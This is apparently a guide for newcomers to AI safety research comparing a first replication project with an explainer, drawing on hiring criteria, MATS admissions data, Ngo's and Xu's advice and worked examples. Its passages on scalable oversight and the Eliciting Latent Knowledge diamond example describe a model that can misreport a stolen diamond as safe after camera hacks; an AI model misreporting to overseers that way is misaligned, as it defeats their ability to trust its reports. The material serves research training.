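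The example profiles are also fairly senior. The research lead is a recognised expert with publications, and the engineers have shipped high-quality code in demanding environments. Explanatory work appears only in the profiles outside research, where the communications lead may already have produced content on AI safety and the policy lead has turned technical research into memos. None of the profiles mentions replications. BlueDot says the profiles are illustrative composites. It also uses the post to advertise its own course, which it says organisations view as a strong signal of motivation. Because BlueDot runs the course, that claim needs independent evidence.

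### What applications ask for

Application instructions are more specific than surveys because they show what a selector will see. Apollo Research's *AI Red Team Engineer* (2026) is a job advertisement. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which newcomers work on safety research with its staff. MATS has a general application for the cohort starting in January 2027. Nanda sets his own test for people who want him as a MATS mentor, and he described the 2025 version in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*.

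| Selector | What applicants send | Tests and interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | A CV and, if they like, links to work samples | A screening interview, a three-hour take-home test, three technical interviews and a final interview |
| Anthropic fellowship | A CV, work samples, references and a statement of interest | Technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion |
| MATS, empirical track | Their background, two answers of 200 to 600 words and two referees' names | A 20-minute reasoning test, assessments of research taste and coding, and often a mentor's own interview or work test |
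| Nanda | A write-up of about 12 hours' research (20 at most) with an executive summary | For the best applicants, five weeks of paid online work ending in a two-week research sprint |

Applicants to Apollo Research can show a first project only through an optional link, and the company neither requires nor encourages a cover letter, which might explain the project. Every stage after the CV tests the applicant directly. Someone who learned a lot from a replication may do better on the take-home test, but the published replication itself probably counts for little.

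Anthropic's fellowship gives applicants more opportunity to present a project. The application form lets them share samples of their work, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic says it cares much more about research ability than credentials, and doesn't require a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers. It looks for people who code well in Python and can make concrete progress on ambiguous problems. A replication can show Python skill, but it shows less of an applicant's ability to handle ambiguous problems, since the published result removes most of the ambiguity.

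Redwood Research asks for a similar mixture. Its careers page lists a deep interest in AI safety and strong communication and collaboration skills, plus machine learning and software engineering skills for technical roles. Redwood's *Member of Technical Staff* describes staff who think about the threats AI poses, analyse countermeasures and communicate their results. Good writing clearly helps with this work, but staff use it to explain their own research.

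Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind turns down researchers who seem promising. The skills he means include finding one's way around a large codebase and writing code that others can maintain, and reproducing a result in a small notebook doesn't show either. DeepMind's older hiring post, which gives a rough test for engineers, is the only employer statement cited here that mentions replication, and even there DeepMind doesn't ask applicants to submit a replication.

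The Alignment Research Center is one of the organisations that provide MATS mentors. Applicants to MATS's theory track skip the central coding assessment and go straight to questions from individual mentors, some of whom may ask for a research proposal. A proposal requires a view about what to do next, which an explainer can leave out. SPAR, another programme that matches newcomers with mentors, tells applicants that mentors on its technical projects typically look for coding and machine-learning ability, while those on its policy projects value good writing.

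None of these organisations ranks a replication against an explainer, and neither do the MATS interviews or the two surveys. Technical selectors ask for coding ability more consistently than for explanatory writing, which gives replication some indirect support, but applicants can show that ability in many other ways.

### Getting into a fellowship

A fellowship gives newcomers an experienced researcher who has watched them work, which is what the hiring managers said they wanted most. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of Anthropic's programme later joined the company full-time, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Like the figures for ARENA's graduates, these don't show how much the programmes themselves helped.

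MATS accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants and says the strongest have a relevant record of research or technical work, credible references and a clear commitment to AI safety. A set of working notes on admissions at MATS (2026) describes what happened to about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. It isn't clear who wrote or checked the notes, so they call for some caution.

According to the notes, language models did the early grading. About 600 applicants reached the mentors, who made around 120 offers. For the empirical track, the models' ratings went into a single score:

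score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

Here R is the rating for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. The multiplier m depends on how well the applicant's experience matches the research they want to join. It is 1 for a direct match, 0.85 for a neighbouring area and 0.60 for a distant one.

Suppose the ratings are out of ten and somebody gets 6 for research skills. That adds 3 points to their score with a direct match and 1.8 with a distant one. To make up the 1.2-point difference through soft skills alone, they would need a soft skills rating 8 points higher. A newcomer who wants to join an interpretability project would therefore gain more from relevant research experience than from excellent communication. An explainer of an interpretability paper might also count as relevant experience if the grader treats it as research. The formula applied to one cohort,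 and MATS may have changed it since.

The same notes suggest that nobody should read too much into a rejection. In three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* had usable data on only 55 to 67 people per cohort, and information from their applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Coding ability may still be important, because mentors rated only those who got in, and if nearly all of them could code well enough, small differences between them might not matter.

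References were modestly related to success. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. People with such referees have often worked in the field already, which could account for much of the gap. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the referee's affiliation only weakly predicted ranking. Given one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had, it would identify the ranked applicant about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The analysis considered only where referees worked, so it can't show how much a strong endorsement helped.

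The closest thing to a direct comparison of empirical and conceptual work is one applicant's account. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports that mentors were most interested in two of the applicant's empirical projects, a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and some evaluations of how well models act autonomously. They asked much less about a survey paper on AI deception or about software engineering. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to the mentor's interests matters far more than other experience. But the empirical projects were original research, so their appeal doesn't show that a replication would have impressed the same mentors. The survey paper also differs from a first explainer, since a survey covers many sources and is usually more work.

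Nanda's test relies less on past experience. Five of the eight people he supervised in one earlier cohort had started with little experience of interpretability. He wants applicants to identify a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and write up what they found, with up to two extra hours for the executive summary. He values clear writing, good choices of problem, technical skill and scepticism, and he hopes to learn something new from the application.

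It would be hard to meet that standard with a plain replication or explainer, because the result is already known. Nanda accepts existing interpretability work, but he holds it to a higher standard than the 12-hour project. Someone who has spent four weeks replicating a paper may do better to use the skills they learned on a new project and submit that instead. The rules allow this, because applicants can spend as long as they like on general learning before the 12 hours begin.

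Selectors also differ in how they treat help from AI. Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models but rejects documents that read like "LLM slop". MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that people in the summer 2026 cohort who were flagged for misusing AI tools on that test were labelled "Cheated". The admissions notes suggest that reviewers tended to mark down applications with more AI-written text, even without an explicit rule. Being marked down for AI-written text is a particular risk for an explainer, because it has to persuade through its prose.

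### Getting a mentor's attention

In his guide, Nanda calls public research output a newcomer's "best credential" for getting a job, a place on a doctorate or informal work with a mentor. He thinks it clearly proves that someone can do research, and says that if the work is good enough, it doesn't matter whether they did it in a prestigious doctoral programme or on their own.

This seems to conflict with the MATS interviews, in which a trusted reference outweighed publications. The two views are easier to reconcile for someone with no connections, who can't get a reference from an experienced researcher on their own but can publish something that persuades one to talk to them. Nanda also says that strong references from trusted people matter, and lists getting one as one of the main benefits of having a mentor. A place on a selective course may help in a similar way, which is part of the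 dispute over whether ARENA is useful mainly as a signal.

Nanda uses "research output" to mean work that has something to report. He says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results and poorly of people who exaggerate their results. A replicator whose numbers don't match the original paper's can therefore still make a good impression, provided they have tested their code and explain what might have gone wrong. An explainer makes the same impression only if it adds something, such as identifying an assumption the original left out.

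Nanda gets many emails from strangers asking for mentorship, and reflexively replies "please apply to my MATS cohort". He advises newcomers to write to less prominent researchers, and to a paper's first author rather than the senior author listed last. The first email should ask for something small, such as a conversation about the paper or feedback on project ideas. It should start with the most important information and show real interest in the recipient's work.

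Language models have made it easier to write intelligent remarks about a paper, so Nanda thinks such remarks are now weaker evidence of an applicant's interest. He thinks research that builds on the recipient's own work takes more effort, and that a link to it is very flattering. A replication with an extension is a good example of such research. A newcomer could write to the refusal paper's first author, say that the result held on a newer model but not for one type of request, and ask whether the author had seen the same thing. The author can answer in a few lines and may learn something.

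An explainer can also start a conversation with the researcher whose work it explains, as Kwa's did with Wentworth, especially if that work is hard to follow. But reading a draft takes the researcher longer than answering a question about one result. A newcomer could shorten the reading by sending a single page that sets out the argument and marks the step they doubt.

Nanda says the conversation may turn into longer-term mentoring if it goes well. When the applicant later seeks a job, what the mentor has seen by then will probably count for more than the project that prompted the first email.

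## How the answer changes with the research agenda

People discover their mistakes differently in empirical work and in theory, so newcomers to each need feedback from different exercises. Someone who has replicated the refusal paper can send its first author a number they can both check, while someone interested in theory may have only a doubt about one step of an argument.

In experimental work, a claim predicts a measurement, and the experiment may give a different result. In mathematics, a proof fails if one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and a single counterexample refutes the conclusion. A student working alone can discover either problem. An informal argument usually fails when someone who knows the subject rejects it and can explain why.

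A rejection is weaker evidence of a mistake than a counterexample is, because experts disagree. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith gives four examples of conceptual research, including Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. Ngo lists the same work among the directions he thinks many newcomers overrate. Someone who explained it perfectly might hear from one expert that they had made a good start and from another that they had chosen a poor topic.

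### Ngo's advice for each kind of work

The 2022 guide by Lorenz and Ngo makes a similar distinction. In his part, Ngo advises people heading for empirical work to reimplement papers. For conceptual and theoretical work, the guide recommends writing a lot, starting with summaries of existing work. Writers can then add their own thoughts while looking for links to known results and for testable hypotheses.

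Lorenz and Ngo also tell these writers to lower their standards until they produce something regularly, and not to put off publishing. This advice probably contributed to the mediocre explainers that readers later complained about. But most feedback on conceptual work comes from readers, so a summary that nobody reads gets little. The guide also suggests seeking feedback privately by emailing the piece to a researcher with specific questions, acting on the answer and reporting back.

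People who want to do theory still need some experience with real models. Lorenz and Ngo suggested finding the most advanced task that GPT-3 could perform and the least advanced one that it failed. They added in 2022 that a beginner might quickly learn something nobody else had discovered. That is less likely now that many more people probe each new model, but theorists can still use the exercise to check whether models behave as their arguments assume.

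Ngo was stricter in his later career advice. He told junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or a theorem, and that they would have to write the code or prove the theorem themselves. His main exception was threat modelling, or working out how AI might cause a catastrophe, though he thought most of that was too vague as well. He thought a senior researcher with enough hands-on experience might be able to work mainly at a high level, but a junior one who planned to do so would predictably drift away from useful work.

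*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seems to count against this, because it consists mostly of proposals and counterexamples yet gave other researchers a problem to work on. But beginners didn't write it, and its proposals are precise enough for others to refute. Ngo himself thinks that asking the right question often matters more than getting a concrete result. His example is game theory, where much of the work lay in asking what the best strategy is in a precisely defined game. He only doubts that many newcomers can do this, because he expects success in theory to be rarer than in other research and to require exceptional mathematical skill.

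He also thinks a shortage of mentors holds the field back. People with little research experience should focus mainly on finding a good mentor, and those who start without one should choose research that gives fast feedback. For someone working alone, experiments and small mathematical problems are therefore better choices than broad arguments about future AI.

### When an explainer comes first in empirical work

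Replication suits interpretability especially well because much of the research runs on small public models. Ngo lists ways to build empirical skills, roughly in order, and puts replication last, after Redwood's bootcamp, ARENA, Hilton's curriculum and Nanda's guide. This fits the advice to do guided exercises first.

An explainer can still be the better first project when the newcomer can't run the experiment, perhaps because it needs a company's private model or an expensive training run. Ngo says that scalable oversight research, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check, is much harder to do outside companies than interpretability research. He also thinks that people overestimate the differences between its three best-known methods, and that the standard presentations hide how similar they are. An explainer could make those similarities clear, though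 a newcomer should first check whether a better explanation has appeared since 2023, when Ngo gave this view.

The writer could take one task, such as checking a long program for security flaws, through all three methods:

- In debate, one AI claims to have found a flaw, another disputes it, and a person judges who is right.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits the check into small questions, copies of a model answer them, and a new model learns to give the combined answer directly.
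- In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate the program, and those evaluations train the next model.

In each case, a person gets AI help to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Someone who went straight to replicating a debate experiment might learn how to run it without noticing this.

Evaluations give another reason to start with an explainer, because it is often unclear what the score means. Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 80% of harmful requests, counting any reply that contains "I can't" as a refusal. A replicator who uses the same rule gets 79% and concludes that the result holds. But if half of those replies say "I can't recommend this, but here is how", the model refused only about 40% of the requests. A writer who has to explain what counts as a refusal will probably want to include an example, and may notice the problem while choosing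 one. This works only if the writer reads the model's replies. A replicator who reads 20 transcripts learns more than a writer who just repeats the 80% figure.

Replicating an evaluation, though, can test how easy it is to implement. Ngo thinks evaluations will succeed only if they are simple and easy to scale, and that the best ones would be easy to implement even for people with no background in alignment. By that standard, a newcomer who can't get an evaluation to work from its description has found a weakness in the evaluation.

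### Replicating mathematics

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center argues that theory resembles experimental work more than it resembles sitting in a room and having a brilliant insight. The theorist builds intuition from thought experiments, toy examples and computations, states a hypothesis, and then looks for a case that refutes it. Xu thinks high-quality feedback is harder to get in theory, but there is enough for steady progress.

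A student can therefore replicate a mathematical result by computing a small case. A good example is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), by Liam Carroll, explains that the low-loss settings of these models lie along flat valleys instead of in a round bowl. This makes the models effectively simpler than their number of parameters suggests.

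Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. For comparison, the loss a² + b² is zero only when both weights are zero. The student picks random pairs of weights between −1 and 1 and counts how many have a loss below some threshold.

| Threshold | Share below it, bowl (a² + b²) | Share below it, valleys (a²b²) |
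| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.785% | 33.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00785% | 5.6% |

In the bowl, making the threshold 100 times smaller makes the share 100 times smaller, because the share is proportional to the threshold raised to the power 1, which is half the number of parameters. In the valleys, the same change shrinks the share by a factor of about 5.9. A student who knows only that the theory gives a power of 1/2 there will expect a factor of 10.

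The student now has the same problem as someone whose replication doesn't match the paper. The code is right and so is the theory, but the student's prediction left something out. If t is the threshold, the exact share in the valleys is

share = √t × (1 + ln(1/√t))

and the logarithm, which the full theory also predicts, slows the decline. With thresholds of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ the factor is about 8.2, and it creeps towards 10 as the thresholds get smaller. Someone who had only read about the power of 1/2 could have written a fluent explainer without knowing that the logarithm existed.

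Rederiving a proof without looking at it covers every case at once, but the student has to judge whether each step follows and can misjudge, as Kwa did in his explainer when he accepted a step that was false as stated. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the student writes the definitions and the proof in a formal language, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow. Lean would reject Wentworth's step 1 without the mixing condition.

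However, the software doesn't check whether the student has formalised the right statement. Kwa's version of efficiency is looser than Pareto efficiency, because it rules out only options that do worse than another in every world. With free mixing, it still leads to a true theorem, in which some weights may be zero, so the software would accept the proof despite the wrong definition. Learning the formal language also takes time, so a newcomer with four weeks should probably formalise one short lemma and compute small cases for the rest.

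Explainers that fill in missing details can be valuable in mathematics too. In reply to Wentworth's call for distillers, a mathematician who had worked in both arithmetic and enumerative geometry wrote that arithmetic geometers expect authors to explain themselves carefully, while poor and incomplete explanations are standard in enumerative geometry. This sometimes lets enumerative geometers move faster, but it leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and sometimes the critical point is in a detail that nobody wrote down.

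That experience is a reason for caution about a claim from a new theory organisation, whose founders include researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Describing the organisation, Jesse Hoogland argues that theory helps to decide which directions of automated research are promising, and that a proof is "worth a thousand experiments" and even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. A real proof may well be worth that many, but an almost-proof with a missing condition can look as convincing as a complete one, so the organisation will need people who can tell the difference. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would noticeably increase the small number of jobs in theory.

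### Making an argument precise enough to fail

Some conceptual problems can also be studied through small cases. Xu advises theorists to specify an example so completely that they could write it down as a circuit. In one of his examples, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, two cameras watch a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The aim is to train a model to report whether the diamond is really there.

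The table compares two rules that a model might learn. The first reports a diamond if both cameras show one. The second does so only if the diamond is there and nobody has hacked either camera.

| Diamond there? | Hacked cameras | First rule reports a diamond | Second rule reports a diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | One or both | Yes | No |
| No | Neither or one | No | No |
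| No | Both | Yes | No |

There are eight possible situations, because the diamond can be there or not and each camera can be hacked or not. The first rule is wrong in only one, but there it reports a stolen diamond as safe. The second rule is wrong in three, each time saying the diamond is gone when it is there. Xu considers the first rule clearly bad and leaves open whether the second would be acceptable. A newcomer who began with the vague idea that the model should "tell the truth about the diamond" now has to decide which mistakes matter.

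Xu then supposes that the two hacks always happen together. Each camera now shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the hack is on. Swapping "diamond" and "hack" in that sentence doesn't change what the cameras show, so a method that relies only on this description can't tell the diamond from the hack. Xu takes such a result as a sign that the toy example may lack structure the real situation has, and he goes back to look for it.

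Checking all eight situations takes a few minutes. Xu says he would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on one stage, such as inventing a method, without testing it against cases. Conceptual research can therefore have much shorter feedback loops than it is known for, if someone can make the question this precise.

### Summary, critique or original position

Many arguments about future AI can't be reduced to a table. A newcomer can test their ability to handle such arguments by summarising one, criticising one or defending a position of their own.

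A summary tests whether the newcomer has understood the author, and the author can usually tell quickly. It is a poor test of judgement, because a newcomer can accurately summarise a bad argument without noticing that it is bad.

Defending an original position is the first project closest to a conceptual researcher's job. Rogers-Smith suggests spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The aim is to find out whether the work is enjoyable and feels productive, so he warns against concluding much from having little to say. The 100 hours would take up more than half of a four-week project, and a beginner's new theory will most likely get no response, which could mean almost anything. Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge are an exception, because a reader can answer one with a counterexample. The Alignment Research Center ran a prize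 for these proposals, and Xu posted the results in March 2022.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would probably tell newcomers to take the risk anyway. They argued that fear of embarrassment holds aspiring researchers back more than anything else, and that people who wait for others to approve every idea never develop their own judgement, like a pianist who looks at their parents after each note. But unlike a pianist, who can hear a wrong note, a newcomer to a conceptual field often can't recognise a bad argument yet.

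A critique of one step in someone else's argument is a good compromise. The newcomer has to form a view, and readers can check that view against the source. The author also has a reason to reply, either to concede the point or to explain what the critic misunderstood. Thornley's paper on coherence theorems drew this kind of response, as did Becker-Kahn's comment about curvature. A newcomer could first send the author a one-page summary of the argument, and raise the objection only after the author agrees the summary is fair. The newcomer should also state in the critique what would change their mind, so a disagreement doesn't turn into an argument about wording.

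### What theory programmes ask for

The programmes that train theorists select mainly for mathematical ability. Iliad, which runs a conference and courses on mathematical approaches to alignment, says in *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* that it will choose applicants based on "estimated mathematical strength". An earlier call, *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, asked for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. An explainer can help with such an application only if it shows that the writer can do difficult mathematics.

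The Iliad Intensive is an entry point for newcomers to alignment. *What is the Iliad Intensive?* describes a month-long version held in April 2026, with 20 one-day modules of about six and a half hours each. The course covered singular learning theory and the theory of how networks train, but also spent one day introducing machine-learning engineering and another on mechanistic interpretability. So even a course for mathematicians includes some of the hands-on work that Ngo recommends.

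Participants who do very well may go on to the Iliad Fellowship, where they do mentored research. Iliad ran the three-month summer 2026 fellowship with Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). Iliad then added three more cohorts starting before the end of the year, and *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* gives short timelines and the number and quality of applicants as the reasons. The October cohort does 11 weeks of research in applied mathematics for alignment.

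More experienced researchers could apply in late 2025 for a six-week residency with the same two organisations. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, the residency focused on developing a research proposal and paid $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. PIBBSS wanted participants to win funding afterwards, either to start research groups or to support other projects. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents, has also recruited mainly doctoral students and postdocs.

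Someone who already knows the mathematics could prepare for these programmes by rederiving a result and trying one new case. Writing a good explainer in four weeks won't make up for a lack of mathematics. As a small test for mathematical research, Rogers-Smith suggests watching a lecture by the researcher Michael Cohen and attempting the assignment. In 2022 Cohen was willing to look at people's answers.

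### Careers that began with explainers

Mark Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller, also began a series of paper summaries, *Intermittent Distillations*, on his blog. He later co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was working at the Alignment Research Center on detecting unusual processes inside neural networks, and had co-written a paper on formalising the rough reasoning that mathematicians use before they have a proof. In September 2024 he published work on estimating the risk of rare failures in neural networks.

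Xu was already working on unsolved questions with Hubinger, an experienced researcher, when he began the series of summaries. His blog lists posts from newest to oldest, and a post on open problems that they wrote together appears below the first summary. His career shows that explaining and research can go together, but it is weak evidence about how someone who only writes summaries would fare.

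The researcher who spent their first few months in the field on "unoriginal pedagogy" fits the advice better. By 2022 they were doing original research, and had spent much of the previous five months on explanatory writing, which left less time for new results. They suspected they had learned more from writing those pieces than anyone would from reading them. This favourable report comes from someone for whom the approach worked, and they don't say what else they did in those first months.

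Carroll wrote his explainer series on singular learning theory after his first research, so it isn't another example of starting with an explainer. *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* dates his master's thesis, which demonstrated abrupt changes in the behaviour of small neural networks, to October 2021. The series followed in June 2023, supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and edited by his thesis supervisor, Daniel Murfet. It presents Watanabe's theorems together with Carroll's own findings, so only part of it explains other people's work.

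Writing the series may still have helped him. In November 2023, he and Edmund Lau published a second explainer, on a paper Lau had co-written, with money from another funder, Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed also supported him as an independent researcher, and he co-wrote papers on how language models develop during training. He then joined Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, as a researcher in a post that Timaeus partly funds. A newcomer who wants to copy this path would need to start with the thesis.

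These stories leave out everyone who wrote an explainer and then left the field. Suppose 200 people wrote a first explainer in 2022 and ten of them became researchers. Today, anyone could collect ten encouraging stories from those researchers. The stories would look the same if 20 people had written explainers or 2,000, so we can't tell from them how likely success was, or whether more than ten would have succeeded by replicating papers.

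Some who left may have made a good decision. One commenter on Wentworth's call thought that a relatively large group of people who want to do alignment research wouldn't be very effective at it, but might do well as explainers or teachers. Someone who learns this about themselves by writing a first explainer has benefited, even though they wouldn't appear on a list of successful researchers.

### Trying both for a few days

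An undecided newcomer could spend the first six working days of the four weeks trying both, with three days on a small replication and three on an explainer. They should choose two sources that interest them about equally and toss a coin to decide which exercise comes first. One claim about GPT-2 small is enough for the replication, and a short argument such as Demski's would do for the explainer. People drawn to mathematics could replace the replication with a computation like the one for the bowl and the valleys.

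The last half-day of each exercise should go beyond the source. The replicator tries a change whose result they don't know, and the writer tries to refute one step of the argument. This is the part of the test most like research. Someone who enjoys matching the published number but loses interest once it matches may prefer engineering to leading projects. A writer who enjoys polishing sentences but resents looking for a counterexample may prefer teaching.

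They should also note what they do when they get stuck. One person might list possible bugs and want to test them right away, while another can't tolerate three hours of debugging but will happily spend an evening working out why a definition seems wrong. Time spent installing software shouldn't count for much, since it depends more on the paper than on the person.

Ngo looks for a particular frustration as a sign of fit. After some experience, people may start to wonder why everyone else is missing the point or doing a task so badly. He adds that people who excel seldom feel that they do, because their own abilities seem normal to them, and a few top researchers told him they had never felt this frustration. Three days are too short for it to develop fully, but irritation at a badly designed plot or an undefined word may be an early hint.

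Other people's opinions can correct some of this. Rogers-Smith recommends asking for an honest assessment and making it easy to give bad news, for example by telling the reader how much it would help to switch early. A newcomer could show both pieces of work to the same person and ask which one they would rather see continued.

The test favours whatever the newcomer has already practised, so a programmer will probably find the replication easier whether or not it suits them in the long run. Rogers-Smith also warns that people often enjoy work more as they get better at it, and can suffer at first because they think they should already be good. Six days can be long enough to discover a strong dislike or an unexpected enthusiasm. A mild preference could easily reverse after another week, so someone with only a mild preference should give more weight to which jobs they would want.
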